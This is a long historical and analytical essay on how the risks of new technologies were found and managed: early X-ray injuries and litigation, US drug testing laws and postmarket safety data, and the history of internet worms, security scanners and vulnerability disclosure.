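Five or six years was much too short. According to *Meningioma*, a review of research on tumours in the membranes around the brain, 1 to 2 gray to the head in childhood can raise the incidence of these tumours 9.5-fold. At low doses they take about 35 years to appear, so a typical case in a child treated in 1904 would have appeared around 1939. Adults treated for ringworm with X-rays as children had a significantly higher risk. *Radiotherapy-Induced Malignancies*, a review of cancers caused by radiation treatment, reports that late tumours led doctors to stop using radiation for ringworm and other benign conditions. The radiologist of 1909 was right to worry about delayed harm, although these findings concern tumours rather than the mental impairment he predicted.

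Burns gave some protection against cancer, because an operator who cut his dose to save his skin also reduced his risk of a tumour. But they also encouraged the false belief that avoiding visible tissue damage was enough to avoid the cancer risk. Doll writes that most experts believed this until the middle of the twentieth century.

### The Galway trial

Victims could have used the courts to force operators to be more careful. In December 1902 Thomas McCullagh, a seven-year-old in Galway, seemed to have part of a needle stuck in his knee. Over the next four months he had seven X-ray exposures at the local college. Those in December lasted 20 to 30 minutes each. The operator, William Haire, had come to the city to teach weaving and had learned to use the machine by watching the professor of physics and his assistant. The boy developed a deep sore that took most of a year to heal, and his family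 sued.

According to Derham's account of the trial, held in Dublin in February 1904, the family lost because the jury found no negligence in the distance of the tube, the length or number of exposures, or the type of machine, though it agreed that X-rays had caused the sore. Expert witnesses disagreed about good practice. One for the family recommended a maximum of about five minutes, while several for the defence described 25 or 30 minutes as normal with older tubes. The judge told the jury that the experts had mostly agreed that the risk of a burn was "infinitesimal" compared with the possible effects of a needle in the knee. Two of those experts, one on each side, had X-ray burns themselves and did not mention them in court.

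Liability for negligence depended on whether Haire had shown ordinary skill. When the ordinary practice of a trade is dangerous, an operator who follows it can injure a child without owing damages. Bringing the case was also a financial risk that few families could afford. The losing side had to pay the total costs, which the *Galway Express* estimated at £2,500 or more, about 43 times Haire's annual salary.

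Some claims succeeded. An American doctor won $6,750 from the maker of the device that had burned him. Even the Galway suit had some effect, because the college stopped taking X-rays when it received notice of it. After the trial, however, the machine went to the local hospital, where Haire continued to operate it. All these cases concerned burns. A patient who developed cancer thirty years later would have found it much harder to prove the cause, or even to find the operator.

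### Protection without measurement

Formal standards arrived late. The European Environment Agency notes that one writer called for the state to license X-ray operators in 1899, but nobody acted on the idea for decades. The first professional safety recommendations, which Surabhi and Ganti date to 1913, advised little more than shielding the tube and standing well away from it. Britain's Röntgen Society called for codes of practice in 1915, when the war was bringing in many new operators, but few people seem to have paid attention. A British committee issued fuller rules in 1921, an international congress adopted them with small changes in 1928, and a numerical limit of 1 rad a week (a hundredth of a gray) followed in 1934.

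Most of the fall in risk had happened by then. Kemerink and colleagues estimate that the American risk fell from 24 per cent for those who started in 1896 to about 2 per cent within seven years, before any professional body had issued a standard. As with steamboats, harm per use was falling well before effective rules existed. Kemerink and colleagues attribute the decline to better technology and changes in behaviour. By 1905, for example, the German researcher who had discovered that X-rays damaged rabbits' testes was working in what a colleague described as a suit of armour. The later decline, from about 1 per cent to almost nothing, overlaps with the standards of the 1920s, but their contribution cannot be determined from the data. Risk may even have risen slightly around the First World War, when poorly trained staff used large numbers of new machines in primitive conditions.

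Standards came late partly because nobody could measure a dose properly. Kemerink, Kütterer and colleagues (2019), in *The skin dose of pelvic radiographs since 1896*, found that modern measurement began only around 1927, so they had to reconstruct earlier doses from details such as the length of a spark or the glow of the metal inside the tube. The average skin dose for a pelvic radiograph fell about 400-fold between 1896 and 2018, but doses varied enormously at every date. Protective equipment was unreliable too. *Ineffectual Protection in Radiology* (1913) describes a leaded rubber cap that let X-rays through, a plate of ordinary glass that a leading manufacturer had sold as lead glass, and a pair of spectacles with only one protective lens.

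Measuring the harm took longer still. Doll explains that in 1895 epidemiology, the study of how disease is distributed among people, dealt almost entirely with infections. For half a century, knowledge of radiation risks came from individual cases and animal experiments, which could show that X-rays caused an illness but not how often. In 1944 March compared death notices and found that leukaemia accounted for 4.57 per cent of 173 deaths among American radiologists, against 0.44 per cent among other doctors. That is about eight deaths, where fewer than one would be expected. The "near zero" risk of 1935 therefore covers only deaths that people recognised as caused by radiation, and the true figure may have been higher.

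In 1956, official reviews in Britain and the United States still could not quantify the risk of small doses. The main evidence for long-term effects eventually came from following about 120,000 people from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Before that evidence existed, the 1934 limit allowed a worker to absorb about half a gray a year.

### What a ban would have cost

By 1900 surgeons depended on X-rays. Beck (1900), in *Errors Caused by the False Interpretation of the Röntgen Rays*, wrote that fracture textbooks from before the discovery of X-rays were no longer authoritative. Preiss explained that when an injured limb was too swollen and painful to handle, an X-ray could show whether the bone was broken, dislocated, or neither. During the Spanish-American War, Fleischman located bullets and shrapnel in wounded soldiers with X-rays. She lost her right arm to radiation injuries and died in 1905.

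A rough calculation suggests that a ban would have been a mistake. Kemerink and colleagues estimate that victims lost an average of 9.5 years of life, which comes to about 3,900 years for all 412. If X-rays saved just a hundred young adults worldwide over several decades, each with forty years left to live, they saved more years than were lost. This calculation leaves out amputations, years of pain, unrecorded deaths and all the harm to patients, but the benefit was probably large enough to outweigh these as well.

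However, operators could have had nearly all of the benefit at much lower risk. They could have stood behind a lead screen and tested the tube on an object instead of a hand without losing any images. Protecting patients involved a harder trade-off. Moving the tube from two inches to twelve inches from a knee four inches thick cuts the skin dose for the same picture by about four-fifths, because the skin is then not much closer to the tube than the plate is. But the exposure has to last about seven times as long, and with the weak tubes of the 1890s an injured person could have had to keep still for hours.

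Licensing would have kept out some of the "medical novices and even ignorant laymen" Beck complained about. It would have done less to protect the licensed experts, who were often the ones dying. *Dr. Mihran K. Kassabian* (1910), an obituary of a Philadelphia doctor killed by X-ray burns at 42, called him one of the most skilful operators. Early animal experiments would have helped more by showing what caused the burns, but a trial lasting a few weeks would have missed the cancers.

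The case for holding back X-rays was strongest for ringworm. A surgeon looking for a bullet could accept a small, distant risk of cancer because the patient might otherwise die. Ringworm of the scalp does not kill, and the children treated with X-rays had most of their lives left for a tumour to develop.

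## Medicines: staged testing required by law

In the 1930s an American company could legally sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt with false labels and impure ingredients. Most people involved thought the law was obsolete, but they disagreed bitterly about what should replace it. After two disasters, Congress required companies to test new drugs in stages, on a few people before many, and to show the results to a regulator before selling them.

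### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs to work against streptococcal infections. Its most famous demonstration came in 1936, when the *New York Times* reported that a drug in the same family had cured President Roosevelt's son of a severe throat infection. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, sales spread widely and companies brought out their own versions.

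Patients took sulfanilamide safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and in September it began sending out 633 shipments (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

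Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. Many of the victims were children with sore throats, who were ill for one to three weeks and in constant pain. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* puts the death toll at 105.

The American Medical Association heard of the first deaths on 11 October and soon identified the poison. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, then assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. Massengill had already sent telegrams asking for the product back, without mentioning that it could kill. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made.

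The FDA could seize the product for misbranding because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to act.

Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have confirmed it, but the company's owner said that nobody could have foreseen the deaths. As with X-ray burns, the experiment that would have prevented the harm was cheap, but nobody had a strong enough reason to do it until people had died. Congress had been stalling over a new drug law, and the deaths hastened its passage in 1938. The law required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it.

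The same poison still kills people where nobody checks for it, although the danger has been public knowledge since 1937. In 2022 more than 300 children in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia died of kidney injury associated with contaminated cough syrups, according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide over the counter in 1957. It supposedly had no side effects, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By 1960 it was on sale across Europe and South America and in Canada. That September the Richardson-Merrell company applied to sell it in the United States.

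The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA. As Clarke explains in *50 Years Ago*, the 1938 law let a company start selling a drug 60 days after filing unless the agency objected. Kelsey objected that the data were incomplete and did not support the company's claims of safety. The company kept sending more material and pressuring her, and she kept refusing. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with hands and feet projecting directly from their shoulders and hips.

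More than 10,000 babies worldwide had birth defects attributed to the drug. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) lists more than 2,500 in Germany and 17 in the United States. Although the drug never went on sale in America, the company had given it to some doctors for experimental use, which the law barely regulated. Drug makers at the time routinely sent doctors new products to try on patients.

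Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was poor, not because she predicted the birth defects. Her refusal lasted long enough for better evidence to arrive from countries where the drug was already on sale. American families were spared partly because European families had already taken the risk. A delay protects people only if somebody uses the time to look for harm, or if somebody else is exposed first. If every country had delayed thalidomide for a year without running better tests, they would all have learned about the birth defects a year later.

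The near miss revived a stalled bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, and Congress passed it in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using well-controlled studies by qualified experts. A drug was no longer approved by default if the FDA did not respond. Companies also had to submit their plans for human trials to the agency, which could change or stop them. Once a drug was on sale, they had to report harmful effects promptly.

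Peltzman (1973) points out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. The thalidomide disaster got the new law passed, but the law's most expensive requirement, proof of effectiveness, had little to do with that disaster. The law's controls on human trials were more relevant, since American women had received thalidomide through doctors' experiments.

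### The trial phases

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then usually tests the drug in people in three phases before approval. Studies after approval are often called phase 4.

- **Phase 1** gives the drug to roughly 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Researchers start with low doses to learn how the body handles the drug and how much of it people can tolerate.
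- **Phase 2** gives it to up to several hundred patients who have the disease. It provides the first real evidence of whether the drug works, helps to settle the dose and reveals the common side effects.
- **Phase 3** usually enrols between 300 and 3,000 patients and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Its purpose is to confirm the benefit and find less common side effects.
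- **Phase 4** follows patients in ordinary use, where they are more numerous, more varied and often sicker than those in the trials.

Drug testing stages release by limiting both how many people take a drug and who is approved to use it. Phase 1 trials will probably reveal a drug that poisons one person in five, when a few dozen people have taken it. Most of the stages also depend on being able to stop the release, which is easier with a drug than with many technologies because the company controls the supply.

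Most of the trials the FDA relies on to approve drugs enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. Six months is far too short to detect delayed harms such as the cancers that X-rays caused.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a drug causes a particular injury in a fraction *r* of the people who take it. If *n* people take it in a trial, the chance that none of them suffers the injury is:

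(1 − *r*)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that a clean trial leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of *r* at which this chance is only 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so:

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

If none of *n* patients suffers a harm, its true rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three".

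| People who took the drug, with no case of the harm | Rate the harm could still have | When a drug typically reaches this number |
|---:|---:|---|
| 20 | 1 in 7 | small phase 1 trial |
| 100 | 1 in 33 | large phase 1 trial |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | phase 2, or a small phase 3 trial |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | large phase 3 trial |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | after approval |

If a drug is tested on 3,000 patients and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as about one in 1,000. At that rate, about 10,000 people would be injured if ten million took the drug. A harm that affects one patient in 2,000 has a 22 per cent chance of not appearing among 3,000 people, and a harm that affects one in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance.

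Even this limit is optimistic, because if half of the 3,000 people in a trial receive a placebo, only 1,500 take the drug and the limit becomes one in 500. It also depends on how many participants could suffer the harm in question. If a trial of thalidomide had included 3,000 patients but only ten women in early pregnancy, it could have missed a harm that affected one such pregnancy in four.

The rule also assumes that a single case would be enough to alert researchers. That is reasonable for a very rare deformity but not for a heart attack, which some patients would have had anyway. Suppose a trial gives 1,500 people the drug and 1,500 a placebo, and the drug raises the risk of a heart attack from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The researchers would expect about 15 heart attacks in the placebo group and 22 or 23 in the drug group. A harmless drug would produce a gap that large about one time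 in five, so they could easily dismiss it as chance even though the drug was causing a heart attack in one patient in 200.

### What appears after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known measure of what trials miss. It covers all 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 and counts three kinds of safety event: withdrawal from the market for safety reasons, a new or stronger boxed warning (the most prominent warning on an American drug label), and a public safety notice from the FDA. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs, or 32 per cent, had at least one such event. The first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Like early steamboat passengers, patients who took those drugs in the meantime did so before the risks were fully known, though the patients were far better informed.

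The 123 events consisted of 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety notices and only three withdrawals. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that companies in Canada withdrew 22 of the 528 drugs approved there between 1990 and 2009, including 19 for safety reasons.

A larger and newer count, *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), found a somewhat lower rate. Of 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019, 130, or 23 per cent, had safety actions. The study tested whether a 2007 law that gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs had made a difference. Among drugs approved before the law took effect, 21 per cent had a safety action within five years, compared with 14 per cent of those approved afterwards, but the difference could have been due to chance. For drugs that did have an action within five years, the median time to that action was 3.1 years before the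 law and 1.8 years after it.

The figures for cancer drugs look much worse. The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition based on an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found that of 52 new cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020, 36 had a later safety action, with a median time to the first of 2.2 years.

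This 69 per cent covers more kinds of event than Downing's 32 per cent, so the two figures do not show that accelerated approval doubles the danger. Mooghali and colleagues also counted ordinary additions to the "warnings and precautions" part of the label, which affected 33 drugs. Boxed warnings affected six drugs, safety notices four and withdrawals two. On Downing's narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23 per cent) had an event, although these drugs also had less time to accumulate events. The letter has no comparison group of cancer drugs that went through the standard process.

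### Why a label change is not net harm

A new warning often makes a drug safer by telling doctors which patients should avoid it, and does not mean that the drug has done more harm than good. In *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, Fan, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that 69 per cent of 214 drugs for rare diseases had safety-related label changes, but only 14.5 per cent had severe ones and none left the market permanently. Most of the severe changes strengthened a boxed warning that the drug had carried from the start. The leukaemia drug ponatinib came off the market in 2013 because it could cause life-threatening blood clots, but it returned two months later because the benefits outweighed the risk for a small group of patients.

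The number of label changes also depends on how thoroughly people look for safety problems. In the study by Mooghali and colleagues, 12 of the 13 drugs whose makers had to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Regulators may have required those analyses because they already had doubts about the drugs, but better monitoring probably explains part of the difference.

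Many approved drugs get little further study of the use for which they were approved. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) looked at 37 drugs that the FDA had approved without requiring new clinical studies. The companies later ran 600 trials of these drugs, with a median of 44 participants. Only 12 per cent of the trials looked solely at the original use, while 60 per cent tested the drug on other diseases. Companies have much less commercial reason to look for new risks among existing customers than to find new customers. Even when the FDA does require studies after approval, companies often delay them or never start, according to *Special FDA designations for drug development* (Michaeli, Michaeli and colleagues, 2023). Staged release in general has this weakness, because a company has little reason to hurry through the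 last stage of testing once its product is on sale.

### Does faster review make drugs more dangerous?

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. The median review took 26.6 months before that law and 9.9 months after a further reform in 2012 (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024, *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*).

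Downing and colleagues found that safety events were 2.2 times as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, after allowing for other differences. Events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline, which suggests that officials may rush decisions to avoid missing it. But drugs that the agency reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest.

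These results make more sense if one separates accelerated approval from short reviews. Accelerated approval means deciding on less evidence, so more of the risks remain to be discovered. A short review means that officials spent less time reading the evidence, which may be because it was clear. Consistent with this explanation, Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs with reviews longer than 400 days had their first safety action much sooner than others, so a long review seems to be a sign of a difficult drug.

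They also found that safety actions came much earlier for drugs in two programmes that speed up development, fast track and breakthrough therapy. That could be because the trials were shorter, or because such drugs treat serious diseases and tend to be more toxic. Drugs are not assigned to these programmes at random, so the data can't separate the two explanations. Patients may also benefit more in return for the extra risk. Michaeli and colleagues conclude that drugs from the special programmes offer greater clinical benefit, but elsewhere in the same review they write that there is no conclusive evidence that these drugs are more effective.

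### The cost of delay

Medicine is unusual in that economists have estimated *C*, the benefit lost while people wait.

Peltzman counted the drugs reaching the American market with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. There were an average of 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the 1962 law, he fitted an equation to the years 1948–1962, using the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than actually appeared. He then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients and compared this with the money patients saved by not buying useless ones. He found a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all drug purchases.

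Peltzman's equation rests on fifteen yearly observations, which are few for an equation of this kind. The number of new drugs had also dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so something other than the law was already reducing it. His equation accounts for that earlier drop, and he also compared the United States with Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This 54 per cent relative fall is somewhat smaller than the 66 per cent fall his equation implies for the same years, but it makes it hard to blame the whole decline on a worldwide shortage of new ideas. Critics of the FDA later used the term "drug lag" for the delay before American patients could get drugs already on sale abroad.

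Peltzman's paper is a stronger case against the requirement to prove effectiveness than against safety testing. He did not count the law's effects on safety, including any disasters that its stricter control of trials prevented. The FDA had already blocked thalidomide under the 1938 law, so the costs he measured did not come from blocking it.

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) examined the opposite change, the faster reviews that followed the 1992 law. They estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, well above their "extreme upper bound" of about 56,000 life-years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. They reached that bound by attributing every withdrawal to faster review and assuming that no patient had benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

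However, the two sides of the comparison are different kinds of number. Philipson and colleagues estimated an economic gain of $14 billion to $31 billion from drug sales and converted it into life-years, at what works out to $100,000 each, rather than counting the lives that the new drugs saved. Drug companies received between $7 billion and $11 billion of that gain. Counting only consumers' gain reduces the benefit to between 70,000 and 200,000 life-years, which is still more than the 56,000 on the other side of the comparison.

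The estimate of the harm is a bigger problem. It relied on reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA, and most injuries are never reported. One of the withdrawn drugs was Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004 that turned out to cause heart attacks. Graham and colleagues (2005) studied patients of Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider in California, and estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 heart attacks across the United States, 44 per cent of them fatal. That implies at least 38,000 deaths. If each person who died lost about 16 years of life, the total for Vioxx alone is more than 600,000 life-years, over ten times the supposed upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs combined.

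An FDA official dismissed Graham's figure, saying it came from a model with too many assumptions. It is also unclear how much of the harm was due to faster review, since a slower review might have approved Vioxx anyway. But if faster review was responsible for even a quarter of the deaths, the loss exceeds Philipson's lowest estimate of the benefit, and at half it exceeds the highest. Whether speeding up the FDA did more good than harm may therefore depend on a single drug. An average over many approvals can look favourable for years until one widely used product reverses it, and common side effects such as heart attacks are hard to detect in trials.

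Delay can do at least as much harm when the disease is spreading. Mulligan (2021) concludes in *Peltzman Revisited* that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because it improved health and changed the course of the whole economy. The vaccines still went through large trials. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial enrolled more than 40,000 people, many more than a typical phase 3 trial does.

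Mulligan also argues that the usual calculations leave out what people do while they wait for an approved drug. Many turn to treatments outside the FDA's control, which may be neither safe nor effective. A fair estimate of the harm a delay prevents would subtract the harm from those substitutes.

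## Networked software: worms, security scanners and the disclosure of flaws

A badly secured computer endangers other machines as well as its own users, because an intruder can use it to attack any machine it can reach, whereas a badly tested drug mostly harms the people who take it. Software also differs from boilers and medicines because some people search for its hidden flaws to use them. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, and an *exploit* is a working method of using one.

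### A network of colleagues

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a network that the American defence department began building in 1969 to connect research centres. David Clark, one of the internet's chief architects, set out its original goals in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The internet had to keep working when parts failed, carry many kinds of traffic and join networks of different designs. Protection against hostile users was not on his list. Clark told the *Washington Post* in 2015 that the designers knew untrustworthy people existed, but "we thought we could exclude them".

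In December 1973, the engineer Bob Metcalfe sent an early warning in a memo to other ARPANET users. He complained that many sites had passwords that were easy to guess, and reported that two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained the master password of one system. But openness also made the network useful. Researchers could often move from one machine to another without retyping a password, because each machine accepted the identity checks made by the others.

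On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. It got in through flaws in two common network programs, through trusted links between machines, and by guessing passwords. It did not destroy or steal any files, but Morris misjudged how often it should copy itself. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. Copies piled up until the machines could do nothing else.

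Morris had no way to recall the worm. A friend anonymously posted instructions for stopping it, but the worm had disrupted the network so badly that they arrived too late to help much.

The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, later said he was present when someone came up with this figure by guessing that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected 10 per cent of them. The astronomer Clifford Stoll surveyed the network at the time and counted about 2,000 machines infected within fifteen hours. The cost is even less certain, and the US General Accounting Office estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million.

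Within weeks the defence department funded a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of attacks and warn administrators. In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under a 1986 computer crime law, and the judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine of $10,050.

John Howard's *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet* (1997) examined 4,299 incidents reported to CERT between 1989 and 1995. Incidents became more common, but apart from attacks meant to knock machines offline, they generally grew more slowly than the internet did. As with steamboats, total harm rose while harm per use fell. Howard estimated that a typical computer was involved in an incident no more than once in 45 years.

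### Windows: features first

In 1999 the judge in the American government's antitrust case against Microsoft found that the company had held more than 90 per cent of the market for PC operating systems in every year of the previous decade. It had won customers with features, low prices and compatibility with older programs. Windows 95 sold seven million copies in five weeks and made it much easier to get online. But anyone who could use the computer could change any file on it. Windows 2000 Server came with a web server switched on by default, so many owners ran one without knowing it.

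Attackers exploited that web server in July 2001. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, found that the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Many belonged to home users and small businesses. The paper cites an estimate that Code Red and its successors cost more than $2.6 billion. That comes to over $7,000 for each computer infected in the first outbreak and may well be too high. In September the Nimda worm spread through email, shared folders, infected web pages and openings left by an earlier worm. The research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to consider replacing Microsoft's web server.

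On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing". When the company faced a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". Microsoft halted the work of about 8,500 Windows engineers so they could take security training and review existing code. The company expected the pause to last a month, but according to Gates it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million.

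Worms kept spreading because most computers still ran software written before the memo. The Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled in number every 8.5 seconds and reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). It disabled cash machines and forced emergency dispatchers near Seattle to work on paper. Blaster followed in August. Early estimates put the number of infected computers in the hundreds of thousands, but Microsoft later said it was at least eight million.

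Microsoft had already published a patch, a correction to the software, for the flaws that each of these worms used:

| Worm | Patch published | Worm spread | Days between |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Nimda (web server flaw) | 17 October 2000 | 18 September 2001 | 336 |
| Code Red (second version) | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 |
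| Zotob | 9 August 2005 | 14 August 2005 | 5 |

A patch helps only people who install it. Slammer attacked a database program that other companies had built into their own products, so some owners did not know they had anything to patch. Even professional administrators were slow to install patches. In *Security Holes... Who Cares?* (2003), Eric Rescorla followed a set of web servers after the announcement of a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Two weeks later, more than two-thirds were still vulnerable. Many administrators acted only after a worm began exploiting the flaw.

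Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, relied much less on owners' diligence. It turned on a firewall, which blocks unwanted connections from outside. XP had included one since 2001, but Microsoft had left it off by default. The update also pressed users to accept automatic patches, restricted the network services that Blaster had exploited and made some common types of flaw harder for attackers to use. These changes broke some existing programs, and many companies delayed the update while they tested their own software with it. Developing the update also took engineers away from the next version of Windows, which reached consumers more than five years after XP.

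Microsoft paid for the repairs but little of the cost of the attacks. Its licences limited what it owed a customer to roughly the price of the software, and it owed nothing to people whose bank or emergency service used Windows. Its main incentive to make the repairs was that large customers were threatening to leave.

The Zotob worm provides some of the clearest evidence that the redesign worked. Anyone on the network could exploit the flaw it used on Windows 2000, but on Windows XP with Service Pack 2 an attacker first needed an account on the machine. Zotob disrupted several American news organisations but left updated XP computers largely unaffected. In the first half of 2009, Microsoft's malware removal tool found infections about 62 per cent less often on Windows Vista than on XP, when both had recent updates. People who buy a new operating system may also be more careful, so the software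 probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The redesign also did not end worms. Conficker appeared in late 2008, about a month after Microsoft had published the patch, and infected millions of Windows machines.

The safety lag was about nine years, measured from Windows 95 to Service Pack 2. The firewall alone could have protected many home users from Blaster, but it had been installed on their computers and switched off for almost two years.

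### SATAN and the fear of arming attackers

In April 1995 the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published a free tool called SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. It scanned computers over a network, listed known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. A stranger could use it to check a company's machines as easily as the company's administrator could. Newspapers quoted experts who compared its release to handing out guns or rocket launchers. Farmer and his employer, Silicon Graphics, parted over the project.

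The feared wave of break-ins after SATAN's release in 1995 did not appear in CERT's figures. CERT recorded 2,340 incidents in 1994, 2,412 in 1995 and 2,573 in 1996. Incidents rose 3 per cent in 1995, compared with 75 per cent the year before, even though the number of computers on the internet roughly doubled in 1995.

This is good evidence against a catastrophe, but it would not reveal a modest effect. Reporting to CERT was voluntary, one "incident" could involve a single computer or thousands, and nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without SATAN. Victims also failed to notice many intrusions. In late 1996 Farmer scanned about 2,200 computers for a survey called *Shall We Dust Moscow?* without trying to hide the scans, and only three sites contacted him. Many sites that failed to notice a scan would also have failed to notice a careful intruder.

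SATAN was also a fairly mild test of that fear. It looked for weaknesses that experts already knew about and that mostly had fixes, and it did not break into anything. A similar free scanner had been available since 1993, so SATAN gave attackers little they didn't already have. CERT had reviewed a test version and, two days before the release, told administrators how to close the weaknesses. The good outcome is therefore weak evidence that it would be safe to release a tool that discovers new flaws or writes exploits for them.

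The tool's supporters had hoped it would push administrators to fix their systems. Farmer's survey, twenty months after the release, suggests it had limited effect. Over 60 per cent of the prominent sites he scanned, including banks and newspapers, had serious weaknesses, compared with about a third of a random sample.

### Does publishing a flaw do more good than harm?

Security researchers argued throughout the 1990s about how to disclose newly discovered flaws. Supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish at once, because companies often ignored private reports. Their opponents thought this gave attackers a head start. Most researchers now practise *coordinated disclosure*, in which they tell the software's maker privately and publish once a fix is released or a deadline passes. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely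 used software, chose 90 days in 2014.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) explain the reason for a deadline in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In simplified form, suppose a company releases a patch after time *t*. Working quickly is expensive, so its cost *K*(*t*) falls as *t* increases, while the harm to customers, *H*(*t*), grows. The company bears only a fraction *λ* of that harm, through lost sales or damage to its reputation. It therefore chooses *t* to minimise

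*K*(*t*) + *λH*(*t*)

whereas the best date for everyone together would minimise *K*(*t*) + *H*(*t*). As long as *λ* is less than 1, the company waits too long. A credible threat to publish makes further delay more costly and brings the patch forward. But if the deadline is too short for the company to meet, publication exposes its customers before they can protect themselves. The best deadline lies somewhere between immediate publication and permanent secrecy.

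The evidence suggests that companies respond to disclosure by patching faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a company almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Makers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, were faster than others, and companies gave priority to severe flaws. Project Zero reported that the average time makers took to fix the flaws it sent them fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, although other pressures on them were also growing.

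The effect of a patch on attacks depends on whether the flaw was already public. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured this with decoy computers in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* When a company patched a secret flaw, attacks jumped and later declined, because attackers could use the patch to find the flaw. When the flaw was already public, patching reduced attacks. Overall, flaws that were both public and patched attracted the most attacks, so people who are slow to install a patch can be worse off for a time.

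In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared full with limited disclosure of security flaws. Attacks began earlier and reached more targets under full disclosure, though the total number of attacks did not change.

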